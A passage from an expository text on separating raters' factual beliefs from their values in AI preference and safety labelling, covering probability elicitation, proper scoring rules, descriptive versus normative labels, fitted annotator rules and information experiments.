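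But a selfish proposer might offer half too. Suppose she has $100 to divide and thinks the other player would certainly accept $50 but has only a one in three chance of accepting $25. Offering $25 would earn her $75 a third of the time, or $25 on average, so she does better by offering half. If she instead puts the chance of accepting $25 at 75%, the lower offer would earn her $56.25 on average, compared with $50 for an even split. If she still offers half, she is giving up money on average, either to be fair or to avoid the gamble. What we can infer about her values from the same offer therefore depends on the probability she states.

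In the surveys that Manski describes, interviewers ask for the "percent chance" of an event, such as having health insurance a year from now. People's answers are often sensible. In 1994, American workers put their chance of being uninsured a year later at about 15% on average, and about 14% of a new sample were uninsured in 1995. But they greatly overestimated their risk of burglary, putting it at about 16% when only about 4% of the later sample had been burgled. Mistaken answers can still help explain choices, because someone who buys an alarm is acting on the risk he perceives. The method only requires that people report their beliefs faithfully.

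An answer of 50% is hard to interpret, because some people seem to use it to mean they have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give either a single number or a range. Someone who knows nothing about a medicine could then answer "0% to 100%", and someone who thought the chance was even could still answer "50%".

Adeline Delavande used probabilities like these to study birth control. She asked a small sample of sexually active young women in Chicago about the effectiveness and side effects they expected from different methods. She then used their answers and their choices of method to estimate how much each consequence mattered to them. Effectiveness, protection against sexually transmitted diseases and a partner's disapproval mattered most.

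Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, used a similar approach with women in southern Mozambique who didn't want to become pregnant within two years. The women showed how likely they thought an event was by placing dried beans on a grid, with 20 beans meaning certainty. They practised on familiar events first, such as going to the market in the next two days and in the next two weeks. If a woman gave the longer period fewer beans, she had misunderstood, and the interviewer could help her. After the practice, interviewers stopped commenting on the answers. For each contraceptive method a woman knew about, and for using none, they asked about the chance of pregnancy within a year, side effects, her partner's approval and several other consequences.

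Forty per cent of the women underestimated the risk of pregnancy without contraception, and most underestimated how well hormonal methods work. Their error about hormonal methods was often very large, but the model predicted that correcting it would hardly change anyone's behaviour. It predicted that correcting the error about pregnancy risk would increase contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among the women who made it. So a project can't tell how much a false belief matters just by measuring how wrong it is.

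Miller and colleagues then told the women that, on average, 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Women who had thought their own risk was lower raised their estimates by an average of 23.5 percentage points, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model had predicted that a change in belief of that size would raise actual use by 4.8 points. The similarity is encouraging, but the 4.4-point rise was in intentions stated in an interview, not in actual use.

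Manski points out that economists who combine measured beliefs with choices still have to make untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population. Choices may also depend on a belief that nobody asked about.

### Rewarding an honest probability

A rater may not think very hard about a probability if nothing depends on it. A project can pay for accuracy, but it needs a rule that doesn't encourage people to exaggerate. One such rule is the quadratic scoring rule:

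score = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what a rater can expect from different answers if he thinks there is a 70% chance that the medicine shortens the illness by more than a day on average.

| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
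| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

He does best by answering 70%. The same is true for any belief. If *p* is the probability he believes and *r* is the one he states, then

expected score = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

He can affect only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p*. Squaring the error is essential. If the project instead subtracted the size of the error from 1, he would expect 0.58 for answering 70% and 0.70 for answering 100%, so he would do better by pretending to be certain.

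Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. Manski notes that researchers proposed them for school exams in 1966. Students would give a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one, which would show how much they knew even when they were unsure of the answer.

The proof assumes that people want the highest expected score. A cautious rater might move his answer towards 50% to avoid a low score, and a rater with a stake in the outcome might shade her answer for the reasons Tsakas gives. The incentive to avoid small misstatements is also weak. If the maximum payment is a dollar, giving an answer 10 percentage points away from one's real belief lowers the average payment by only a cent. The project also has to know the right answer before it can pay anyone, so it can use the rule for the medicine's average effect but not for how much a day of illness matters. Payment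 can still help reveal whether a rater is stating a belief because it suits him.

### Forms that score accuracy separately

AI developers usually separate facts from values less thoroughly, by adding a box for accuracy to the rating form. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early version. Annotators marked where an answer went wrong, rather than only choosing the better of two answers, using three categories: irrelevant or repetitive text, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model on each category and added the three scores together with adjustable weights, so a developer could change how much completeness mattered without asking anyone to check the facts again.

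More recent rubrics are more detailed. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer health questions, physicians wrote criteria for judging the answers to each conversation. Each criterion belongs to a category such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides whether an answer meets each one. The points are value judgments, so writing them down lets other people see and change them. But physicians supplied both the medical knowledge and the points, whereas in Denver the experts only rated the bullets.

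Some projects collect accuracy scores alongside an ordinary choice, as Elhassan and colleagues did with clinicians in 2026. A researcher could then use a form of judgment analysis, regressing the clinicians' choices on the differences in accuracy and harmlessness between the two answers to estimate how much weight each score had. If an accuracy score was demonstrably wrong, the project could correct it and predict the new choice instead of automatically reversing the label.

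An accuracy score only reports what the rater believes. If response A claimed that the medicine saves three days, rater 1 would mistakenly give it full marks for accuracy. The separate box lets a pharmacologist find his mistake, though it doesn't correct it. But if response A recommended the medicine without mentioning how many days it saves, the score wouldn't reveal his false belief, because it covers only what the text says. To find that belief, the project has to ask him what consequences he expects.

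### A question sequence for the medicine example

A project could show the raters both responses and then ask five questions:

1. **Belief:** "By how many days does this medicine shorten the illness, on average? Give one number, or a range if you prefer."
2. **Confidence:** "What is the percent chance that it shortens the illness by more than one day, on average?"
3. **Importance:** "Think of a treatment with the same side effects as this medicine. How much time would it have to save before you found it hard to choose between taking it and waiting?"
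4. **Verdict:** "Which response is better, A or B?"
5. **Verdict if the belief were false:** "Suppose good trials had found that this medicine shortens the illness by half a day on average, and its side effects were what you expected. What is the percent chance that you would choose response A?"

If the raters knew themselves perfectly, they might answer like this:

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
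|---|---|---|
| Belief | 3 days | Half a day |
| Confidence | 90% | 5% |
| Importance | 1 day | 4 hours |
| Verdict | A | A |
| Verdict if the belief were false | 38% | 88% |

The importance question asks about a trade-off because two raters might both rate a quick recovery "8 out of 10" and mean different things. Rater 1 values recovering a day sooner as much as avoiding the side effects. Rater 2 needs only four hours, a sixth of a day, so a day is worth six times as much to rater 2 as avoiding them. The project can use these answers to predict their corrected verdicts. Half a day is less than the day rater 1 requires, so he should prefer waiting, but it is more than the four hours rater 2 requires, so rater 2 should not.

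The last question gets the corrected label directly. Manski describes a similar survey question, in which Americans aged 50 to 64 gave the chance that they would buy optional Medicare cover if the premium doubled to $90 a month. The researcher doesn't need to know how people make the decision, but people have to predict their own choices accurately. If rater 1 answered 90%, his prediction would conflict with his answer about importance, and the project should ask him why. People's separate answers don't always add up to the verdict they give directly, so both are worth collecting.

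The last question describes what rater 2 already believes, so her answer can't show whether she chose A because of the time saved. The project could also ask both raters to suppose that the medicine saves no time. Only the side effects would then remain, so both should usually prefer waiting. A rater who still expected to choose A would have some other reason, such as liking its tone or believing that the medicine prevents complications.

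#### Which question should come first?

Asking about recovery times before the verdict may change the verdict, because a rater who would have chosen the friendlier response might start thinking about them instead. Asking for the verdict first avoids this, but the rater may then give beliefs that justify his choice. Miller and colleagues first recorded which contraceptive each woman used and then asked about her beliefs, but she had made that choice before the interview. A labelling project could ask half of its raters for the verdict first and see whether the share choosing A differs between the two halves.

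The question about a false belief should come last in either case, because it contains a number. In many experiments on anchoring, telling people an arbitrary figure shifted their estimates towards it. Manski notes that the effect seems to be weaker for people who know more about the subject. A rater who had just read "half a day" might report it as his own belief, particularly if he had no firm opinion before. For the same reason, the first question doesn't suggest a number, and the confidence question comes after it.

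#### What the extra questions cost

If reading two responses and choosing one takes two minutes, and each of the other four questions takes 20 seconds, the full sequence takes two thirds longer than the choice alone. For 10,000 labels, the total would rise from about 333 hours to 556. Asking the extra questions for a random tenth of the labels would add only 22 hours, but the project would then have to estimate the beliefs behind the rest.

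Each rater may only need to answer the importance question once, because the value of a day should apply to many treatments for the same illness. Beliefs are harder to ask about, because a real answer may contain a dozen claims. The project should concentrate on the claims that could change the verdict, and a short open question about the rater's main reason would help find them.

#### How well people know their own weights

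The importance question is probably the least reliable of the five. The clinicians who judged intelligence from inkblots couldn't accurately describe the weights they had used. But part of the difficulty may be putting weights into words or numbers. Dhami and Mumpower describe studies by Reilly and Doherty in which people were quite successful at picking out their own weights from several sets.

A project could use both findings by estimating rater 1's weights from his scores for imaginary treatments, then showing him a few descriptions, such as "would accept these side effects to save one day" and "would accept them only to save three", and asking which fits him best. It should also repeat some treatments. When researchers give people the same case twice, the two verdicts are usually only moderately correlated, so a rater who changes his answer between the fourth and fifth questions may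 simply be inconsistent.

When a rater's stated weights differ from the estimated ones, the estimate isn't automatically right. Rater 1 might see that his quick choices put almost no weight on side effects and decide he had been careless. In the 1970s, Hammond and his colleague Berndt Brehmer built a computer program that let people express their weights, compare them with someone else's and see the effect of changing them. A rater who changed his weights after using such a program would have revised his values himself, rather than having the project correct them.

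## Do separately collected facts and values add up to the judgment people make directly?

A team that asks people for facts and values separately can calculate a judgment from their answers, but it needs to check whether that judgment matches the one they would have given directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented rules in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that the calculated judgments were harsher than the direct ones.

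### Four invented codes

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four short codes. Each listed three features, and an item broke the code if it had any of them.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals, for a school | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
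| Pets, for an apartment building | The dog is large; it is not well groomed; it appears aggressive |
| Comments, for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

For each code, they collected 2,000 photos or comments in which at least one feature could arguably be present. They recruited 3,373 people to label these items through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

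In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting a single "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, and nobody worked in more than one condition for the same code.

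### How large the gap was

For each item, the researchers compared the percentage of each group whose answers amounted to a violation. The average difference was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. These averages ignore which group was harsher, so chance inflates them considerably. Even if both groups judged identically, two sets of 20 people would differ on average by about 10 points on an item that 20% of people consider a violation, and about 13 points on an item that splits people evenly.

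Chance differences mostly cancel out if we keep track of their direction. Measured this way, the descriptive condition still produced more violations under all four codes. The gap was less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

The conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference, so the results for comments are evidence of a small average shift, not of clear differences on particular comments. For meals, the differences were concentrated in doubtful cases. Where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, the conditions differed significantly on up to 63% of items.

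The descriptive and normative labels may differ because the descriptive group knew less about the situation. An outfit that looks modest at a party, for example, might look revealing in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group about the setting but not the code. For pets, they asked people to identify features to judge whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Knowing the setting made no detectable difference to the labels for meals or pets (p = 0.22 and 0.08), and the third group's labels still differed significantly from the normative ones under all four codes. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%.

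The researchers ruled out two other explanations using a sample of the items. The results did not differ significantly when they asked whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated the code, or when they asked about the features before the verdict.

### Three chances to find a violation

Some of the gap could come from the way the code combines features. Consider a meal that has none of the three prohibited features, and a labeller who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

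1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

The calculated label is therefore wrong almost three times as often as any single answer. A person who judges the meal as a whole might have only one chance to report a violation by mistake, so calculated labels could be harsher even if both groups saw the same things. The size of this effect depends on whether the errors are independent. If a careless labeller sometimes ticks all three boxes, the error rate for violations stays at 5%.

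Accumulated errors can't be the whole cause, because the two groups already differ on individual features, where each answer is a single yes or no. People in the normative condition reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people in the descriptive condition. Combining the features then enlarges the difference. If one group reported each feature 10% of the time and the other 5%, and the reports were independent, the calculated violation rates would be 27.1% and 14.3%, a gap of about 13 points instead of 5.

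The two groups' feature answers aren't fully comparable, because the researchers asked them slightly different questions. The descriptive group said whether a feature was present, while the normative group marked features as reasons for a verdict. Someone in the normative group who had just judged a slightly sweet breakfast acceptable might have answered "no" to high sugar because there was no violation to justify. Asking about features first didn't significantly change the verdicts, but it may still have changed the feature answers.

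A project could learn more by applying the code to each normative labeller's own feature answers. A labeller who marks "fried food" and also says the meal is allowed has not applied the code as written. If most labellers' feature answers match their verdicts, the gap must come from how they judge or report the features.

### Can the judgment be decomposed after all?

Balagopalan and colleagues found that applying a rule to yes-or-no answers from people who don't know it doesn't reproduce the verdicts of people who do. They conclude that normative judgment "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". That conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because other ways of separating the facts from the rule might work better.

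The researchers think people may have given items the benefit of the doubt in the normative condition because wrongly finding a violation could harm somebody, whereas a mistaken description is only inaccurate. If so, the labellers were like the nurse and the pharmacist, who agreed about the chance of liver damage but required different amounts of evidence before calling a remedy unsafe.

For example, a labeller might think there is a 60% chance that a dog in a photo is aggressive. If she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, her threshold for reporting that the dog appears aggressive is 50%, so she answers "yes". After reading the pet code, she might consider it three times as bad to exclude a harmless dog as to admit an aggressive one. Her threshold is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, so she answers "no", even though her belief about the dog hasn't changed. A project that asked her for the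 probability, and separately how bad each mistake would be, could predict both answers.

*Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration* (2023) similarly suggests that labellers in the two conditions imagined different consequences of being wrong and adjusted their beliefs and labels to suit. This is plausible, but in MIT News' *Study*, an article about the labelling experiment, Balagopalan said that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". One test would be to tell some labellers that a violation leads to a friendly reminder and others that it means the owner will have to give up the dog. If the consequences of mistakes explain the gap, the second group should find fewer violations.

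Probabilities won't help with every feature. A labeller may know exactly how big a dog is and still not know whether it counts as "large". The project could ask for the dog's weight in kilograms and let whoever writes the code set the limit. There is no equivalent measurement for "appears aggressive", which is partly a judgment about how much growling people should have to tolerate.

The labellers may also have applied a more complicated rule than the one they read. A labeller might see an obscene word in a comment but allow the comment because it quotes an insult to complain about it. Content policies often include exceptions like this. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI models apply content policies to images and text, distinguishes rules that determine whether another rule applies from rules that shift its threshold or override it. The rule the labellers read, "any of three features",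 includes none of these interactions.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, found a related problem in a test that asks language models whether everyday actions are acceptable, unacceptable or neither in a given culture. The single answer combines whether a norm applies with whether the action conforms to it. Separate questions distinguished these two decisions for the most advanced models but not for small open ones. If people also decide whether a rule applies before they judge whether it was broken, a list of features omits that first decision, although a project could ask about it too.

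### What later studies add

Nobody appears to have repeated Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment with new labellers. MIT News reported that the researchers wanted to try it with experts such as doctors or lawyers. Two other studies help show how far the result might generalize.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone saw the same definitions, but people were randomly assigned to one of five screen layouts. When both categories appeared on one screen, people marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. When the questions appeared separately, they marked 28.2–33.5% as hate speech and 54.4–59.0% as offensive, depending on the order.

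Layout alone therefore changed the answers by up to about 7 points. Balagopalan and colleagues' normative group had an extra question on the screen, so a difference in layout might explain much of the gap for clothing and comments, but it is less likely to explain the 15-to-20-point gaps for meals and pets.

Kern and colleagues also trained language models on the labels from each layout. The models did no better on test labels from the same layout than on test labels from a different one. Balagopalan advises developers to match the training context to the context where they will use the model. Matching may matter when the labellers answer a different question, but it didn't help in Kern's study, where only the arrangement of the questions changed.

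More encouraging evidence for calculated labels comes from Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They had GPT-4.1 score texts from 0 to 10 on six factors without seeing the moderation rules. The factors were offensive wording, relevance to a harmful theme, approval of the act described, step-by-step methods, vivid detail, and neutrality. The researchers then applied fixed rules to the scores. A text had harmful intent, for instance, if

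harmful theme > 3, approval > 3, and approval − neutrality > 2

A news report that quotes a threat might score 8 for harmful theme, 4 for approval and 7 for neutrality. It would pass as safe because its approval score doesn't exceed its neutrality score. Unlike a simple "any of three" rule, this rule can make an exception for quotation.

Five people with research backgrounds in language processing judged 200 of the texts directly, using the same definitions of three criteria. The table shows how often the labels matched.

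| Criterion | Two people agreed | A person agreed with the calculated label | The majority agreed with the calculated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive on the surface | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| Harmful intent | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Usable instructions for harm | 83% | 92% | 98% |

On average, the calculated label matched a person's judgment more often than another person's judgment did. The definitions were detailed, the annotators were specialists, and the scores were graded instead of yes or no. Any of these could explain why the calculated labels did better here than in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. But the figures don't show whether the calculated labels tended to be harsher when they disagreed with people's judgments, and agreeing with written definitions is easier than agreeing with what people would decide if someone might lose a pet.

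### Which label should count as correct?

Balagopalan and colleagues trained some image and text classifiers on the descriptive labels and others on the normative labels, then tested them all on new items with normative labels. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often found violations where the human judges had found none. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger language model with the descriptive labels improved it by only 2.1%.

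These figures show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. They don't show that the normative labels were right, because the test counted every departure from them as an error. Zhang and colleagues instead counted every departure from the calculated labels as an error when they tested four language models that judged texts directly. In real conversations between people and chatbots that contained harmful intent or usable instructions but not both, the models judged both features correctly only 6% to 17% of the time. For example, one model decided that the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" contained usable instructions as well as harmful intent.

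Balagopalan and colleagues say it is an open question whether people should evaluate the facts first and then apply a rule, or reach a judgment first and then give reasons. They point out that juries don't usually report their factual findings before their verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. These practices show that direct judgment is common and accepted, but it can still produce mistakes.

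When the direct and calculated labels differ, which one to use depends partly on why they differ. If a labeller thinks a meal contains a full serving of vegetables and weighing it shows that it doesn't, the calculated label should use the measured amount. If a labeller knows how much sugar the meal contains but thinks the code should allow it on a birthday, her direct label reflects her values. A school enforcing the written code would still use the calculated label, but a school that wants to know which meals people find acceptable would use hers. If labellers differ only in how much doubt they tolerate before finding a violation, neither label rests on a demonstrably false belief.

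A preference label is supposed to reflect what the rater prefers, so the calculated label has less authority there. When the calculated label conflicts with the rater's direct choice, the questions may have covered the wrong facts, or the formula may be one the rater would reject. The conflict alone doesn't show that the rater made an error.

### Fitting a rule to each annotator

A project can also learn each annotator's rule from their labels instead of imposing one. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, do this with Annotator Policy Models in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They want to know why annotators disagree about whether a chatbot's answers are safe, without asking annotators to explain their labels, since explanations take time and may not describe how people really decided.

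Annotator Policy Models build on concept bottleneck models, which first convert a text into a list of concepts that a person can understand, such as "weaponry", and then predict the label from that list alone. An ordinary classifier predicts the label directly from the text, through calculations that are hard to interpret. In an Annotator Policy Model, the list of concepts for a text is the same for every annotator, but each annotator has their own rule for turning concepts into a label. The approach resembles judgment analysis, except that a machine decides which features each case contains.

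#### The concepts

To build the list, Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every safety-relevant word or phrase in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers. They removed near-duplicates and merged related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Another AI model then measured how similar each text was to each concept, and the researchers kept the closest matches, about 10 per text.

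The researchers intended the concepts to record what a text contains and to leave its interpretation to the annotator. Many do this, including "vaccination" and "firearms", but others, such as "harm", "toxicity", "poor judgment" and "ethical violations", both describe and evaluate. When the researchers fitted a rule to GPT-4o's safety labels on a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the concept with the largest weight was "offensive content". We learn little about what the annotator finds offensive from a rule that labels offensive content unsafe, because the machine had already judged what was offensive.

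#### The two kinds of rule

The researchers fitted two kinds of rule, both of which treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each concept present:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(starting value + sum of weights of the concepts present)))

The weights can't be negative, so a concept can make a text look more dangerous but never safer. In the rule fitted to GPT-4o's labels on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "violence" 0.26.

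The other kind is a list of conditions, any of which is enough to make a text unsafe (disjunctive normal form). GPT-4o's list included "weaponry" on its own, and "drug types" together with "exchange of goods or services". Balagopalan and colleagues' codes have the same "any of these" structure, but here the computer chooses the conditions to match the annotator's labels, so a condition that produces too many false alarms is likely to be left out.

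Neither kind of rule can easily represent an exception. For example, an annotator might accept a description of a weapon if the chatbot also condemns violence. Condemning violence is then a concept that makes a text safer, and the researchers assumed such concepts wouldn't matter. They could add a concept for texts that describe a weapon without condemning violence, but they would have to think of it first.

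#### How well the rules fit

Oesterling and colleagues first used five language models as annotators. The fitted rules predicted the models' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy on BeaverTails and 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix. The paper reports accuracy of over 80%, but that was true for only three of the five models on BeaverTails and none on WildGuardMix. When many texts are safe, a rule can also have high accuracy while missing many of the unsafe ones. The list of conditions for one small model, Qwen3-4B, found only 47% of the BeaverTails texts that the model had labelled unsafe.

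In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The fitted rules recovered this difference, relying on drug concepts when the annotator accepted weapons and on weapon concepts when it accepted drugs.

They also checked whether the rules could predict how annotators would label a text after it was edited. For each text that an annotator had labelled unsafe, they used the fitted rule to identify the concepts responsible. GPT-4o then edited the text just enough to change the rule's prediction, and the annotator labelled the new version. In one case, instructions for secretly shipping a bomb became instructions for shipping a gift. The rule's predictions matched the annotators' new labels for most of the edited texts.

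This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it shows that editing the text according to the rule often changes the label. But replacing a bomb with a gift removes everything that might have worried an annotator, so it doesn't show which detail mattered. Some edits also changed very little. GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb intact and added a note that they were fictional, and the annotator, also GPT-4o, then labelled the text safe.

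#### What the rules showed about people

The researchers then turned to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The users often tried to provoke a harmful answer, and the raters judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. The researchers used 54 concepts, including descriptions of what the chatbot did, such as "changing the subject". They fitted one rule to each rater's labels and another to labels from safety experts, then looked for conditions that appeared only in the rater's rule.

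Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues interpret this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these cases to unclear instructions.

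The fitted rules alone don't establish these explanations. A rater who labels a conversation unsafe after a racist remark and a mild reply may have rated the wrong part, or may think a mild reply to racism is unsafe. Both could produce the same label, so the project would have to ask which part the rater was judging.

The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which raters with a college education labelled unsafe and those with a high school education or less labelled safe. Oesterling and colleagues present these as differences in perspective and safety priorities, but don't claim that group membership causes them. The second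 difference could equally come from beliefs about the facts, since some raters may have thought the cough was more likely to be serious, or that the user was more likely to drink tea instead of seeing a doctor.

### When the annotator noticed different facts

The machine assigns the same concepts to a text for every annotator, including those who saw something different in it. If an annotator doesn't notice a false claim, the fitted rule treats her as someone who noticed it and didn't mind.

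A hypothetical annotator labels 90% of answers unsafe when she notices a false medical claim, and 10% when she doesn't. If she noticed every false claim, the logistic regression would give "false claim" a weight of 4.4. But she notices only half of them, so she labels 50% of the answers with false claims unsafe, and the weight falls to 2.2. A second annotator notices every false claim but considers only some of them dangerous, and he also labels 50% of these answers unsafe. His weight is also 2.2, although false claims worry him less than they worry her.

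Editing the text doesn't distinguish them either. If the researchers remove the false claims, both annotators will label 10% of the answers unsafe, as the fitted rule predicts. The rule can therefore pass the counterfactual test and still be wrong about what the first annotator values.

A learner makes the same mistake if it assumes that rater 1 knew how little time the medicine saves. More accurate facts from the machine wouldn't help, because he didn't base his choice on them.

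The three approaches get their facts and rules from different places, so a mismatch with someone's direct judgment can mean different things.

| Study | Source of the facts | Source of the rule | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | People who hadn't seen the code | The written code | People report features differently once they know the code, or don't apply it as written |
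| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1's scores | Thresholds chosen by the researchers | The person noticed something else, or draws the line elsewhere |
| Oesterling and colleagues | Concepts detected by AI models | Each annotator's own labels | The concepts miss something the annotator noticed, or the rule is too simple |

A project could instead ask each rater what they noticed and believed, and fit that rater's rule to what they report. This would cost more than using a machine, and it relies on raters reporting their beliefs accurately. But the project could use the machine to choose which answers to ask about, such as those where it detects a false claim and the rater labels the answer safe. The project could ask the rater whether the claim is true and, if the rater says yes, show them the evidence and ask for the label again. The first annotator would then label more of these answers unsafe,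 while the second would have no reason to change his labels.

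## What happens to a preference when the false belief behind it is corrected?

Economists and political scientists use information experiments to find out how far people's choices and opinions depend on what they believe. Showing a rater the evidence and asking for the label again is a small experiment of this kind. In the studies below, most people accepted the correction at least partly, but their preferences often changed much less than their original beliefs would have suggested, and sometimes not at all.

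### How an information experiment works

The researchers ask everyone what they believe and what they prefer, give the correct fact to a randomly chosen group, and then ask everyone both questions again. The control group, which isn't given the fact, shows how much people's answers change simply because they are asked twice.

Suppose a project did this with 200 people like rater 1, who all believe that the medicine saves 3 days. The results might look like this:

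| | Believed days, before | Believed days, after | Choose the medicine, before | Choose the medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the fact | 3 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Control group | 3 | 2.8 | 88% | 86% |

The belief fell by 2 days in the first group and by 0.2 in the control group, so the correction itself accounts for 1.8 days. In the same way, it accounts for 36 of the 38 percentage points by which the medicine lost support. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the belief on the preference:

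36 points / 1.8 days = 20 percentage points per day

This assumes that the correction changed the preference only by changing that one belief, which random assignment doesn't guarantee. The note may change the label just by making people think about time (salience), as a question about recovery times asked before the verdict might. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly (experimenter demand). The note in the Bangalore chatbot study could easily have had this effect, because it endorsed the recommended treatment as well as explaining it. Comparison with the control group can't reveal either problem, because its members never see the note.

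A more useful test is to show the note to people who already knew the fact. Rater 2 already believes the benefit is half a day, so the note won't change her belief, and any change in her label must have another cause. The project can also compare people who had overestimated the benefit with people who had underestimated it. The fact should move their preferences in opposite directions, while a wish to please would move them in the same direction. Researchers can make people less likely to answer to please them by disguising the correction, measuring preferences again weeks later, or asking for something that takes money or effort, such as a donation.

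### When belief and preference both move

Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, asked 488 New York University students for the percent chance that they would graduate in each of several groups of subjects, and how much they would expect to earn at age 30 with each degree. The students were wrong about other people's salaries, on average overestimating the earnings of women with degrees in business or economics by 31% and those of men by 17%. Wiswall and Zafar showed them the real figures and asked again a few minutes later.

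Before the correction, if one student expected a subject to pay 1% more, relative to the humanities, than another student did, her odds of choosing it over the humanities were about 1.6% higher. But when Wiswall and Zafar compared each student's answers before and after the correction, a 1% rise in expected earnings raised the odds by only 0.15%, which wasn't clearly different from zero (p = 0.144). When they left out answers that had changed by more than $50,000, the estimate rose to 0.275% and became statistically significant.

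For example, a student who is equally likely to choose business or the humanities might learn that business would pay her 20% less, relative to the humanities, than she had thought. Her chance of choosing business over the humanities would fall from 50% to 41% if the comparison between students predicted her response, but the changes within students suggest it would fall only to 49%.

Wiswall and Zafar's explanation is that students who like a subject also tend to expect higher earnings from it. Comparing different students therefore mixes the effect of expected pay with the effect of liking the subject. Comparing a student with herself a few minutes later removes the second effect, because how much she likes the subject is unlikely to change in that time. A labelling project could make the same mistake by comparing raters with different beliefs. If people who like taking medicines also tend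 to think that medicines work, this comparison would exaggerate how much a correction would change their labels.

Careless answers could also explain the small response, since they can make a real effect look smaller. To check this, the researchers had a separate group answer twice without any new information. The answers were consistent enough that they estimated the resulting bias at only 1.6%. Another possible cause is that changing subject late in a degree is hard. The effect was nearly twice as large among first- and second-year students, but still far smaller than the comparison between students implied.

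Wiswall and Zafar's main estimate uses every student's first and last answers, without a control group. They randomly varied which statistics students saw in the middle of the survey, but everyone had seen all of them by the end. They acknowledge that a page of salary figures might have made students attach more importance to pay. On average, students lowered the earnings they expected from business and engineering, yet their odds of choosing either over the humanities rose. The students may have lowered their expected earnings from the humanities further, or they may have been thinking about money. A general shift of this kind wouldn't by itself create the estimate of 0.15%, which depends on whether the students who revised their expectations most also changed their plans most.

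In 2016, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal asked 1,193 people in the United States to estimate five figures about immigrants (*Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, 2020). The average participant thought that immigrants made up about 35% of the population, when the true figure was about 13%, and that 24% of immigrants were unemployed, when the true figure was about 6%. The other questions covered illegal immigration, imprisonment and the ability to speak English. Half of the participants then saw each correct figure beside their own estimate, and the other half, the control group, did not.

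The people who saw the figures became more favourable towards legal immigrants. According to PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020), they were less likely to say that immigrants had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages over the past ten years. Most of the change came from Republicans and others who had started with negative views, and some of them also changed their minds about policy. In a second experiment, the effects were still present a month later, when it seems unlikely that people would still be trying to please the researchers.

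Participants saw all five figures together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The figures may also have changed beliefs that nobody asked about. Grigorieff and colleagues expected people who learned the figures to see immigrants as more like themselves, in which case the new attitude would depend on more than the unemployment rate. A statement about advantages and disadvantages is partly factual, so the changes in policy views are better evidence that preferences shifted.

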